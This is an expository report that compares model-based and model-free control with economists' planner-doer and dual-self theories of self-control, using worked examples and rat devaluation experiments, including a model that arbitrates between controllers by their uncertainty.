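# Model-based and model-free control as a conflict between two selves

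## Two controllers, two selves, and what would count as a conflict

Model-based and model-free control are two ways of choosing an action. A model-based controller uses a model of the world to work out what each action leads to. A model-free controller has no such model, so it compares stored estimates of how much reward each action has brought and takes the action with the highest estimate. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from reward what to do, and neuroscientists now use them to describe planning and habit in animals and people. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give an everyday example of planning and habit leading to different actions. Someone who has moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may turn towards the old address while talking to a friend or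 listening to the radio.

Economists have a theory in which a far-sighted planner struggles with a short-sighted doer within each person, and they use it to explain why people pay to put options out of their own reach. It is not obvious whether an agent that combines planning with habit has this sort of conflict. The driver's wrong turn might come from a clash of purposes, or it might be a plain mistake, and telling the two apart requires some formal tools.

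### How each controller values an action

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) lists four ingredients of a reinforcement learning problem. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing at a fork in the road. An action is something the agent can do there. A transition is the resulting move to the next state, which may depend partly on chance. Utility, or reward, is the immediate worth to the agent of what it gets. This depends on the agent's needs, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

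Most such agents also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward one step later by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. The long-run value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards.

Suppose the driver reaches a fork. Left leads to the old street and right to the new one, and driving down either street ends at a front door. Arriving home is worth 10, arriving at any other door is worth 0, and the turn itself earns nothing. Let γ be 0.9. Before the move, turning left was worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and turning right was worth 0.

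Now the driver moves house. A model-based controller changes only the location of home in its model and recomputes. Left is now worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the controller turns right on the first evening, even though it has never driven home that way. This takes little computation with two streets, but as Drummond and Niv point out, searching every possible sequence of actions soon takes too much computation to be practical.

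The model-free controller holds four numbers: 9 for turning left, 0 for turning right, 10 for driving on along the old street, and 0 for driving on along the new one. These are its cached values, and the news of the move cannot enter them. A cached value lumps together all the reward that the agent expects from then on, and the controller keeps no record of the parts, so it has no way to subtract the part that has changed. It has to act and find out. After each action it computes a reward prediction error, δ, and uses it to correct the cached value:

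δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state (it is zero if the journey has ended). The learning rate α, here 0.5, is the fraction of the prediction error that is added to the estimate.

On the first evening, the driver turns left out of habit. The reward is 0 and the old street still has a cached value of 10, so the prediction error at the fork is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and the value of left does not change. At the door the error is 0 − 10 = −10, and the value of the old street drops to 5. On the second evening, the error at the fork is therefore 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5, and the value of left falls to 6.75. If habit always took the action with the highest cached value, it would keep turning left, because the value of left would shrink towards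 0 without reaching it while the value of right stayed at 0. Suppose instead that from the third evening the driver pays attention and the planning controller chooses right.

| Evening | Turn | Prediction error at the fork | Cached value of left | Cached value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | left | −4.5 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 4.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
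| 5 | right | 4.5 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| 6 | right | 3.38 | 6.75 | 6.19 |
| 7 | right | 2.25 | 6.75 | 7.31 |

After the seventh evening, habit favours the new road too. If the driver kept trying both roads, the cached values would settle at 0 and 9, the figures the planning controller had on the first evening.

The habit in this example is out of date but not short-sighted. Its value of 9 for turning left came from a reward one step away, discounted at the same 0.9 that the planning controller uses. Drummond and Niv insist that "neither system is the devil and neither is irrational." By Dolan and Dayan's criteria, the turn is habitual because it does not depend on what the driver now wants or where the road now leads. Goal-directed action requires both knowing what the action will bring about and wanting that outcome at the moment of choice.

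### The planner and the doer

In economics, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) instead models a person as an organization with a planner, who cares about utility over a whole lifetime, and a doer, who cares about utility now. It likens the conflict between them to the one between a firm's owners and its managers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2017), written for Thaler's Nobel prize, stresses that these selves exist at the same time, whereas earlier theories had set a person's present self against their future self.

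Having two selves at once helps with an old puzzle. *The Willpower Paradox* asks how a person can want most of all to eat the chocolate and, at the same time, want to recruit self-control against eating it. This is hard to make sense of if the person is a single self with a single ranking of options, but not if the desires belong to different parts of the person.

The planner can use willpower to hold the doer back, or it can impose rules that limit the doer's choices. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025), the doer's impulse is the extra utility it would get from consuming a little more. The planner applies willpower until that impulse falls to zero at the planned level of consumption, which leaves the doer with less utility. This loss is the self-control cost. Someone with a high self-control cost and a large credit limit might do better to cut up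 the credit card.

The theory predicts that compulsory pensions raise total saving, because saving that way takes no willpower. The Academy cites later evidence that they do. This finding fits the theory, but it would also arise without any inner struggle if people never got round to adjusting their other saving.

Shefrin writes lifetime utility as a sum of utilities in successive periods, each multiplied by a higher power of a discount factor, which is the form that long-run value takes in reinforcement learning. The planner therefore corresponds to a controller with γ close to 1, and a doer that cares only about the present corresponds to one with γ equal to 0. The driver's habit doesn't match this doer, because its γ is 0.9. In Shefrin's account, the doer's impulses and the person's habits both belong to fast, automatic thinking, but many of the habits serve the planner. For example, a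 rule such as never dipping into capital saves willpower because the person follows it without thinking. Anyone who equates the doer with habit has to explain why habit so often serves the planner.

### Why anyone would pay to lose an option

The best-known evidence for a divided self is commitment, which means giving up an option in advance so that one cannot choose it later. Economists call the set of actions available at the moment of choice a menu, and in the standard theory a menu is worth as much as its best option. Removing the best option makes the menu worse and removing an inferior one leaves its value unchanged, so a consistent agent may be indifferent to losing an option but will never pay to lose one.

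The passage of time does not create a conflict between earlier and later selves if the agent discounts at a constant rate. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. With a constant rate, the relative weight of the two years is the same in 1957 as in 1956, so the later self confirms the earlier plan. Strotz called this the harmony case and proved that, in his setting, no other way of discounting by distance in time guarantees it. With any other discount function, a person who foresees the change of mind has a reason to precommit or to choose a plan that takes later disobedience into account. The usual discount factor in reinforcement learning, γ, is Strotz's constant rate. An agent that has one reward function and one γ, and reliably takes its best action, therefore has no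 reason to precommit.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, found a way to let an agent gain from a smaller menu even though its preferences never change. In the morning a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows that at lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. They give each option x two numbers, a commitment utility u(x), which is how good it is when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation utility v(x), which is how strongly it pulls at the moment of choice. The value of a menu A is then

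U(A) = max (u(x) + v(x)) − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. At lunch she picks whatever has the highest u + v, and the distance between the temptation utility of her choice and that of the most tempting item is her self-control cost.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 4. When both are on offer, she still eats the vegetarian dish, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. In the morning she would therefore give up anything less than 3 to book a table at a vegetarian restaurant. If the hamburger's pull rises to v = 8, its u + v is 12 and she eats it. The menu is then worth 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger, and she would give up as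 much as 6 to book the vegetarian restaurant.

Strotz disagrees with Gul and Pesendorfer about who gains when an option is removed. In Strotz's theory, the self that would have used the option loses, so removing it is never a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is one person with stable preferences, and she is simply better off without it. The same question comes up for any agent with two controllers. A gain by the planner's measure is a gain for the whole agent only if the other controller has no competing interest.

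*Pruning* means removing an action in advance from those the habitual controller can take, which is a little narrower than commitment. Cutting branches from a planner's search is a different operation, which this report calls search pruning. A person who takes another road loses the old turning for both planning and habit, though a machine's designer may be able to block it for habit alone.

### Three tests

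The *full-information test* is whether the controllers would still disagree if both were fully informed. A model-based controller is fully informed when it has a correct model and enough time to search it, and a model-free controller is fully informed when it has enough experience of every action for its cached values to settle. If they would still disagree, they have a difference of aim, meaning that they differ in reward or in discounting; otherwise they have only a difference of estimate, meaning that they pursue the same reward but differ on what brings it.

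The driver's two controllers fail this test because they stop disagreeing once further driving updates the habit. Suppose instead that a bakery on the left-hand road gives a reward of 4 at the turn itself, and that stopping there uses up the evening. A controller with γ = 0.9 compares 4 with 9 and turns right, while a controller with γ = 0 compares 4 with 0 and turns left. Both already have the correct numbers, so more driving will never make them agree. The definition of model-free control allows a habit to have its own reward or discount factor but doesn't require it, so the matter has to be settled case by case.

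Two controllers pass the *control test* if each can drive action when the other favors a different action. They fail if the habit always gives way to the planner or if the planner never prevails. The result depends on arbitration, the rule that determines which controller acts or how much weight each gets. The driver passes because habit produces a left turn when the driver is distracted, and planning produces a right turn when the driver is attentive.

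The *commitment test* is whether the planner would give something up to remove an option. The sacrifice matters because a consistent agent may be willing to lose a useless option if it gives up nothing else.

An agent can pass the commitment test without any difference of aim. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in *Enforcing rules on oneself* (1985). An absent-minded person who has to run an errand on the way to work may choose a different route, because on the usual road they will fall into their usual thoughts and nothing will remind them of the errand. No part of this person is against the errand, yet they give up the usual route and presumably lose some time.

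The same holds for the driver at the fork. If inattention leaves the turn to habit one evening in five, and habit still favours the old road, the planner's expected value for an evening with both turns open is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2. With the left turn closed, it is 9. By the planner's estimate, closing the left turn is therefore worth giving up any amount less than 1.8, even though both controllers serve the same goal, getting home. The standard argument against giving up value to remove an option assumes that the agent reliably chooses the best one available, which this driver doesn't do.

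This makes commitment weaker evidence than it first seems. The diner valued her three menus at 10, 7 and 4. The driver's options fall in the same order, with "right only" at 9, "both" at 7.2 and "left only" at 0. An observer who saw only these rankings could not tell a craving from a lapse of attention. Everyday tricks are often just as ambiguous. Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* mentions people who put the alarm clock across the room so that they cannot turn it off from bed. At seven in the morning, the sleeper may really value sleep over work, or may reach for the clock without thinking.

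The change over time is more informative. The planner's willingness to give up reward to close the left turn should disappear once the habit has learned the new road, which takes seven evenings in the example. With the bakery and the γ = 0 controller, that willingness would last as long as the bakery does. However, the cached value of left stays at 6.75 from the third evening onwards because the agent no longer goes there, and a planner that closes a road from the start prevents the habit from correcting its mistake about that road.

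Some habits are hard to fit into the division between aim and estimate. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) separates four ways in which a person can decide badly. The person may underestimate how likely future consequences are, or how large, and both of these are errors of estimate. The person may discount them too heavily, which is a matter of aim. Or the person may act without evaluating consequences at all. A habit of this last kind, which only links a situation to a response, has no estimate to correct and no obvious aim to compare with the planner's. It can still control what the person does, and a planner could still have reason to give something up to stop it.

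## The patient and the impulsive self in Fudenberg and Levine's model

In Thaler and Shefrin's theory, the planner and the doer would disagree however much experience they had, but the theory covers only spending and saving. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) turned the idea into a game that applies to any decision with consequences over time. The model is unusually explicit about what the two selves have in common, and it quantifies the utility lost with each act of self-control.

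### A game between two selves

The model divides time into periods, and the person starts each one in some state, such as a level of wealth. A long-run self, which cares about every period, moves first and chooses a self-control action, which can range from no effort to a great deal. This effort changes how much each option appeals to a short-run self, which lives for only that period and takes the option that then appeals most. Its choice helps determine the next state, where a new short-run self takes over.

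Both selves get the same utility from the current period. If eating cake tonight is worth 5 to one, it is worth 5 to the other. The long-run self also counts future utility, discounted by a constant factor γ per period, while the short-run self ignores it. In reinforcement learning terms, they share a reward function, but the long-run self has a discount factor of γ and the short-run self has a discount factor of 0. The long-run self therefore gives up pleasure tonight only for the sake of later short-run selves.

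The long-run self can act on the world only by changing what the short-run self wants. For example, it can make the short-run self want the fruit, but it cannot eat the fruit itself. It also cannot commit to how much effort it will make in future, because it faces that choice again in every period.

The model's assumptions are mostly about effort. Any effort lowers both selves' utility from whatever the person ends up doing. Enough effort can bring about any available act, however strong the temptation. (In Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, by contrast, control is impossible in some moods.) Utility varies continuously with effort and with the act, and where the short-run self is indifferent between two options, a negligible effort breaks the tie. Effort does not affect the next state, so willpower cannot grow with practice.

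From these assumptions, plus a technical limit on how fast utility can grow, Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game has the same solutions as a problem with a single decision-maker, who picks acts to maximize

Σ γ^(t−1) · [u(s_t, a_t) − C(s_t, a_t)]

Here u(s, a) is the immediate utility of act a in state s when the long-run self makes no effort. C(s, a) is the self-control cost, the least utility the long-run self must give up to get the short-run self to do a. The proof works because a self that lives for one period has no reason to bluff or bargain. It takes the act that appeals most, so the long-run self knows how it will respond to every level of effort. Choosing an effort therefore amounts to choosing an act and losing C(s, a) in utility.

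For most applications, Fudenberg and Levine also assume that the cost of self-control, C, depends only on the immediate utility of the most tempting option and that of the option taken. In the simplest version, C is a constant k times the difference between these two utilities.

### Cake or fruit

Suppose a diner can have cake, which gives 5 units of utility now and takes away 6 later (discounted to the present), or fruit, which gives 2 now and has no later effect. The short-run self compares 5 with 2 and wants the cake. The long-run self values the cake at 5 − 6 = −1 and the fruit at 2, so it prefers the fruit. But choosing fruit means forgoing 3 units of immediate utility, at a self-control cost of k per unit, which reduces the fruit's value to 2 − 3k. The diner chooses the fruit if 2 − 3k is at least −1, or equivalently if k is at most 1 (at exactly 1 the two options tie).

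With k = 0.5, the self-control cost is 1.5 and the fruit is worth 0.5. In the game, the long-run self makes just enough effort to lower the appeal of the fruit from 2 to 0.5 and that of the cake from 5 to 0.5 or just below. The short-run self then takes the fruit willingly. With k = 2, the fruit would be worth −4, so the long-run self makes no effort and the diner eats the cake. The long-run self still considers the fruit the better dessert, but resisting the cake would have a higher cost than eating it.

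A menu with only fruit is worth 2. With cake added, the menu is worth 0.5 if k = 0.5 and −1 if k = 2. The diner would give up to 1.5 to have the cake taken off the menu in advance if k = 0.5, and up to 3 if k = 2. Gul and Pesendorfer's example of the woman who books a vegetarian restaurant follows the same pattern. Their formula gives these values if the commitment utility is the long-run self's total and the temptation utility is k times the immediate utility. However, their theory allows anything to tempt, whereas in the linear dual-self model an option tempts only in proportion to the immediate pleasure it gives.

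### Pocket cash and the nightclub

The diner gains from removing the cake only if doing so takes less effort than resisting it. In the 2006 model, the long-run self can remove it in an earlier period with almost no effort, because the short-run self of that period will be gone by dinner and is therefore indifferent to the menu.

Fudenberg and Levine's main example is saving. Someone has wealth of 100, gets logarithmic utility from spending, and has γ = 0.9. Without a self-control problem, the best plan is to spend a tenth of wealth in each period. But if all the money is within reach, the short-run self wants to spend everything, so the more the person saves, the more temptation they must resist. With a linear cost of self-control, the optimal share to save is γ / (1 + k(1 − γ)). For k = 1 this is about 0.82, so the person spends about 18 in the first period instead of 10 and also incurs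 a self-control cost.

Now put the money in a bank. Each period begins there, where the person withdraws an amount of pocket cash, x, but has nothing to buy. It continues in a nightclub, where the person spends some amount c out of that cash. Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, write the long-run self's objective as

Σ γ^(t−1) · [u(c_t) − g(u(x_t) − u(c_t))]

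where g turns the utility forgone at the nightclub into a self-control cost. If the person withdraws exactly what the long-run self wants to spend, c equals x, the difference inside g is zero, and so is the cost. The person takes out 10 and spends it all. The bank achieves everything that perfect willpower would have achieved.

It does so only as long as nothing unexpected happens. In this version of the model, a person who finds extra money at the nightclub spends all of it if it is at most k times their pocket cash, and saves some only if it is larger. With k = 1 and 10 in pocket cash, a windfall of 5 goes entirely on drinks, while the same 5 credited at the bank would raise the evening's spending by only 0.5. A similar calculation explains a puzzle about risk. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, and standard theory then implies that they would also refuse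 extremely favorable large bets. In the dual-self model, small wins and losses change one evening's spending, where they matter a lot, whereas the person spreads a large win over a lifetime.

Carrying little cash is not in itself good evidence of two selves, because a person who fears thieves would do the same. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the two explanations predict different responses to windfalls, since someone worried only about theft would treat an unexpected gain the same way at the bank and at the nightclub. But they concede that quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with a bank in the model, predicts exactly the same response to a windfall as their own theory. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, each day's self gives extra weight to its own day, so the conflict is between today's self and tomorrow's, as in Strotz. They prefer their own theory partly because it usually has a single solution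 where the other has several, which is a matter of convenience more than of evidence.

By 2011 Fudenberg and Levine no longer took the bank literally. They treated pocket cash as whatever sum a person feels entitled to spend, perhaps because of a private rule such as "no more than $100 tonight". This is more realistic, since most people at a nightclub carry a bank card. But it also makes the commitment harder to observe, and a private rule does not really remove the option of spending more. If the rule holds without effort, something else in the person must be enforcing it, and the model does not explain what.

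Restricting options can also backfire. Some smokers buy cigarettes by the pack to avoid keeping many in the house, although cartons are much cheaper per cigarette. If a law allowed shops to sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month, these smokers could no longer ration themselves by buying one pack at a time, so they might stock up on cartons and smoke more.

### Does resisting get harder the more there is to resist?

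So far, the cost of resisting temptation has been proportional to the temptation. Fudenberg and Levine think the cost function is convex, so that resisting twice the temptation costs more than twice as much. They base their argument on an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in which participants memorized a two-digit or seven-digit number, then walked to a table and chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad before reporting the number in another room. With real desserts on the table, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, against 41% of those remembering two. With photographs instead, the figures were 45% and 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

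If self-control and memory draw on the same mental resources, a longer number should make the cake harder to resist. This does not show that the cost of self-control is convex, because a linear cost would fit just as well if memorizing seven digits raised k, as Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge. They argue for convexity on the grounds that if using up resources on digits makes further self-control costlier, using them up on self-control should do the same. They support this with work by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who held that willpower is a limited resource, a claim that other psychologists have since disputed. The dessert experiment could also be explained by remembering digits stopping some people from deliberating at all, rather than making self-control costlier.

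Suppose the cost is convex, equal to a quarter of the square of the immediate utility forgone. Choosing fruit over cake then costs 9/4 = 2.25, which leaves the fruit worth −0.25, still better than the cake's −1. If a mental load counts as 1 extra unit of utility forgone, the added cost of choosing fruit rises to (4² − 1²)/4 = 3.75. The fruit is then worth −1.75, so the diner eats the cake.

Next, take the load away and add a small slice, which gives 3 now and costs 2 later.

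| Option | Utility now | Cost later | Value when only fruit and slice are on offer | Value when all three are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2 | 0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Small slice | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cake | 5 | 6 | not on offer | −1 |

The diner prefers fruit to the slice when those are the only options, but takes the slice once there is cake as well. Choosing fruit over the cake would take too much self-control, so the diner compromises on the slice. This could not happen if the cost of self-control were linear, because adding the cake would raise the cost of choosing fruit and the cost of choosing the slice by the same amount. In *Uphill Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2009) use a similar example of a dieter who can skip a small dessert but settles for it when a large one is also available.

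Gul and Pesendorfer derived their formula from four axioms about how a person ranks menus. The first requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, and the second requires it to be continuous. Under the third, Independence, a person who prefers one menu to another must still prefer it when the same chance of a third menu is mixed into both. The fourth, Set-Betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. This axiom allows for temptation because the combined menu can be worse than A, whereas a standard decision-maker would value the two equally.

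The linear dual-self model satisfies all four axioms. With convex costs, Independence fails and the other three still hold. For the diner with the mental load, a menu of fruit and cake is worth −1, the same as a menu of cake alone, because the diner gives in. Suppose a coin toss after the choice decides whether any dessert arrives. Only 1.5 units of expected utility are then at stake in resisting, and the added cost falls from 3.75 to about 1.31, much less than half its earlier value. Fruit is now worth about −0.31 and cake −0.5, so the diner chooses fruit, and the menu with both is better than the menu of cake alone. Independence requires that two menus that were equally good without the coin toss stay equally good with it.

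Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, explain a taste for compromise without convexity, by keeping Independence and loosening Set-Betweenness. In their model, the person does not know in advance what will be tempting, and may want a compromise on the menu in case the temptation is strong. Someone who saw only the person's ranking of menus might be unable to tell whether the person finds each additional bit of self-control harder or is uncertain about future cravings.

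Better evidence for convexity comes from choices between money now and more money later. In data from Keren and Roelofsma (1995), which Fudenberg and Levine report, 82% of participants preferred about $175 immediately to about $192 four weeks later. When both rewards were delayed by a further 26 weeks, only 37% preferred the earlier one. A linear cost can explain that drop, because nobody is tempted by money half a year away. But the share choosing the immediate reward also fell, to 39%, when each reward had a 50% chance of being paid, without the extra delay, which a convex cost predicts and a linear one does not. Fudenberg and Levine argued for convex costs in 2006, before they learned of these data. They note, however, that a later and very small experiment failed to find the effect.

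The model does less well when Fudenberg and Levine try to fit it with fixed numbers. It implies that people spend all of any unexpected gain below a certain threshold. To explain the experiments on risk, the level of spending at which self-control sets in has to range from about twice a person's pocket cash to more than 4,000 times that amount. The largest figure comes from a thought experiment with prizes in the millions, but they list this spread among the model's main deficiencies.

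### A less short-sighted self

The other deficiency they list concerns timing. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, much depends on how long a period is, which the theory does not specify. Giving up the cake in the period when it is on offer is as hard as resisting it, but giving it up one period earlier takes no self-control. This holds whether a period lasts a month or a minute, so with short enough periods, anyone could escape temptation by deciding a minute ahead.

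Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, repair this by letting the impulsive self care somewhat about the future. Its discount factor is now γμ, where μ lies between 0 and 1. One can read μ as the chance that the current impulsive self survives into the next period, or as the extra impatience of a single, lasting self. Setting μ to 0 recovers the original model. The self-control cost now depends on how much an act lowers the best discounted total the impulsive self could get, including future treats.

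The diner in the earlier example, with a linear cost and k = 2, eats the cake if it is there. Suppose that a period is a day, μ is 0.8, and the harm from the cake is distant enough that the impulsive self still ignores it. The long-run self can book a table somewhere without cake n days in advance. This saves it 3 units on the day, but the impulsive self already minds losing the cake when the booking is made, and overruling it then costs 2 × 0.8ⁿ × 3. (Both figures are discounted by γⁿ, which cancels out.) Booking is worthwhile if 2 × 0.8ⁿ is less than 1, which requires at least four days' notice. A diner who considers booking only the day before will not book, and will eat the cake.

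A more impatient impulsive self can be easier to deal with. If μ were 0.4, one day's notice would be enough, because the impulsive self would hardly be tempted by tomorrow's cake. An impulsive self almost as patient as the long-run self would take the later harm into account and choose fruit on its own. Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which the agent refuses a commitment at intermediate levels of impatience but accepts it when the impulsive self is even more impatient. A sharper conflict between two selves therefore does not always make a commitment more attractive, because the impulsive self may have a say in whether to make it.

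The revised model also fits how people value delayed money. Myerson and Green (1995) asked people how much money now would be as good as $1,000 after various delays. Their answers implied an annual interest rate of 132% over the first week, about 41% between one month and six months, and about 7% between ten and twenty-five years. The model produces this gradual fall if the impulsive self is partly patient, whereas a completely short-sighted self would make the rate drop once, after the first period, and then stay level.

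If the cost of self-control is convex and depends only on effort in the current period, resisting two cakes offered together is much harder than resisting two offered a minute apart. To avoid this, the 2012 model treats willpower as a stock that self-control uses up and that recovers over time, so resisting the first cake makes the second harder to resist.

### One self or two

Fudenberg and Levine remark that their model of two selves describes equally well a single self whose behavior results from two interacting subsystems. Their theorem supports this reading because it replaces the game between the selves with one maximization. They cite brain-imaging evidence that impulsive and planned choices involve different regions, but they call their model's fit to the brain crude and do not base their argument on it.

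Neither self acts from habit. The short-run self knows what each option will give it immediately and picks the best, and it learns nothing from one period to the next. A model-free controller with a discount factor of 0 would eventually behave the same way, because after enough dinners its cached values would settle at 5 for cake and 2 for fruit. Fudenberg and Levine come close to this idea in their conclusion, where they suggest modeling the short-run self's expectations as the product of stimulus-response learning, which depends only on the past. The long-run self could then train the short-run self, for example by forming a habit of eating sweets only at dinner, so that less self-control is needed later. They offer this as a conjecture and do not build it into the model.

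The two selves pass the full-information test. Both already know what the cake gives now, and telling the short-run self about the 6 units of later harm would change nothing, because it gives them no weight. The selves in the 2012 version also pass, as long as their discount factors differ enough to make them rank the options differently. The two selves differ in aim, but only in how they discount the future, not in what they enjoy. For this reason, Fudenberg and Levine measure the person's welfare by the long-run self's utility. By that measure, removing the cake is a gain, even though the short-run self at dinner gets 2 instead of 5.

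The two selves also pass the control test. At k = 0.5 the diner eats fruit although the short-run self wanted cake, and at k = 2 the diner eats cake although the long-run self ranked fruit higher. But the long-run self can always get its way by exerting self-control, and it gives in only when the effort would leave it worse off, whereas the driver who turns towards the old house while talking to a friend has made no such calculation.

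The commitment test gives the clearest result. At k = 0.5, the long-run self would give up to 1.5 to have the cake removed from the menu. Unlike the driver's wish to close the old road, this wish lasts as long as cake is available, because the short-run self was never mistaken about the cake.

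## Rats that work for food they no longer want: arbitration by uncertainty

Experimenters have watched planning and habit compete for control of a single action, mostly in rats, though nobody has watched a long-run self exert effort on a short-run self. A rat that has earned food by pressing a lever hundreds of times will often keep pressing after it has lost its appetite for that food. The best-known explanation of this behavior, a computational model from 2005, gives the rat's planner and its habits the same goal, even though the rat appears to be in conflict with itself.

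### Making a rat stop wanting its food

A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then put its nose into a food tray, called the magazine, to collect a pellet. Next, away from the lever, the experimenters devalue the food by letting the rat eat its fill or making it ill after eating, so that it no longer wants any. Finally, they put the rat back with the lever and count its presses without delivering any food.

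If the lever still delivered food during the test, the rat could learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would weaken. The rat also learns from finding the magazine empty, but so does a rat that still wants the food. If the rat that no longer wants the food presses less, it must have combined two facts it learned at different times: the lever brings this food, and this food is no longer any good. A model-based controller can combine them, but a controller that uses only cached values can't, because a cached value doesn't include what the reward was.

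In one version of the experiment, each rat worked for pellets in one chamber and for sugar solution in another. By the end of training, it had earned about 500 rewards from one lever and about 50 from the other. The rat then had an hour to eat as much as it liked of one of the foods, followed by 15 minutes with each lever. Two days later, the experimenters repeated the test with the other food. This let them compare how each rat used a lever when it was full of the food that lever produced and when it was full of the other food.

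Rats that had just filled up on a lever's food pressed that lever less if it had earned them 50 rewards, but not detectably less if it had earned them 500. When the experimenters offered them both foods afterwards, the rats ate at least four times as much of the other food, so they had clearly lost their appetite for the one they had filled up on.

The rats with damage to one of two neighboring areas of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, behaved differently.

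| Rats | Lever that had earned 50 rewards | Lever that had earned 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (10 rats) | pressed less for unwanted food | no detectable change |
| Damage to prelimbic cortex (10 rats) | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Damage to infralimbic cortex (7 rats) | pressed less for unwanted food | pressed less for unwanted food |

All three groups had learned to press equally fast, so the damage seems to have changed how the rats controlled the lever press rather than whether they could learn it. Rats without the prelimbic area acted from habit even after little training, while rats without the infralimbic area kept planning even after a lot of training.

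A similar split runs through the striatum, deeper in the brain. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (2004), Yin, Knowlton and Balleine trained rats on a schedule in which a lever press earns sucrose only after some time has passed. Pressing faster earns little extra, and such training tends to produce habits. Rats with damage to the outer (dorsolateral) part of the striatum learned to press, but their pressing did not become habitual and still depended on whether they wanted the sucrose. Damage nearer the middle had the opposite effect in *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005). These rats had two levers for two different foods, and their choices no longer reflected which food they wanted or whether pressing affected their chance of getting it.

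Damage to the infralimbic area also brings planning back in rats that have already formed a habit, so these rats must still have known what the lever produces. An intact, overtrained rat also knows which food it will get and doesn't want it, but this doesn't stop it from pressing. This is good evidence that the two controllers pass the control test, since each can determine what the rat does when the other favors the opposite. Planning stops the press after short training, even though the cached value still favors it, and habit drives the press after long training.

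Long training does not always produce a habit. A rat that can choose between two actions for two different foods remains sensitive to devaluation. Magazine entry, the action closest to the food, also remains sensitive, but the evidence for this is weaker. Few experiments have reported it, and in one of the main ones the effect was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats. Any theory of how the brain chooses between planning and habit has to explain these exceptions as well as why long training usually produces habits.

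### The more certain controller acts

Daw, Niv and Dayan presented the 2005 model in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They argue that planning and habit make different kinds of error, and that the brain should use whichever it expects to be more accurate at the time.

The task in the model is a small tree. From the start, the rat can press the lever or enter the magazine. If it enters the magazine straight away, it finds nothing. If it presses, food arrives, and it then gets the food by entering the magazine but loses the chance by pressing again. The value of an action is the probability that the trial ends with something the rat wants:

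Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum is over possible next states. At the end of a trial, the value is the worth of the outcome. The formula does not discount because the trials are short.

Both controllers estimate this quantity and how far off their estimates might be. The planner, which Daw and colleagues call the tree-search system, learns the transitions and the value of each outcome, then works back through the tree to find the value of each action. It keeps a probability for each tree it might be in, and these probabilities produce a spread of possible values for each action. The model then adds more uncertainty at every step of the search. This computational noise represents the errors that any real planner makes in a large tree, where it has to prune the search and take other shortcuts.

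The caching system stores a spread of possible values for each action. After each step, it adjusts this spread to fit the stored values of the next state. Looking up a stored value requires no search, so it adds no computational noise. But the caching system makes poorer use of experience because, as with the driver's habit, what it learns at the end of one trial changes the value of the first action only on a later trial. The planner can update that value immediately.

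Both controllers also allow for changes in the task by gradually discounting old observations, so neither ever becomes completely certain. Certainty here is about the odds, not the result of any one trial. If a lever delivers food half the time, a controller that was sure of those odds would have zero uncertainty.

For each action, the agent uses the average value from the controller whose spread has the smaller variance. It then chooses an action at random, favoring those with higher values. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a larger β means that the agent picks the highest-valued action more consistently.

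The figures in this example are invented, but they are roughly the size that the simulation produced. After a little training, the planner's variance for the lever press is 0.015 and the cache's is 0.030, so the agent uses the planner's value, which is 0 once the food is worthless. Entering the magazine first is also worth 0, so the agent presses half the time. After long training, the planner's variance is 0.008 and the cache's is 0.006, so the agent uses the cache's value, which is still 0.8 after devaluation. With β = 5, the agent presses with a probability of about 98%.

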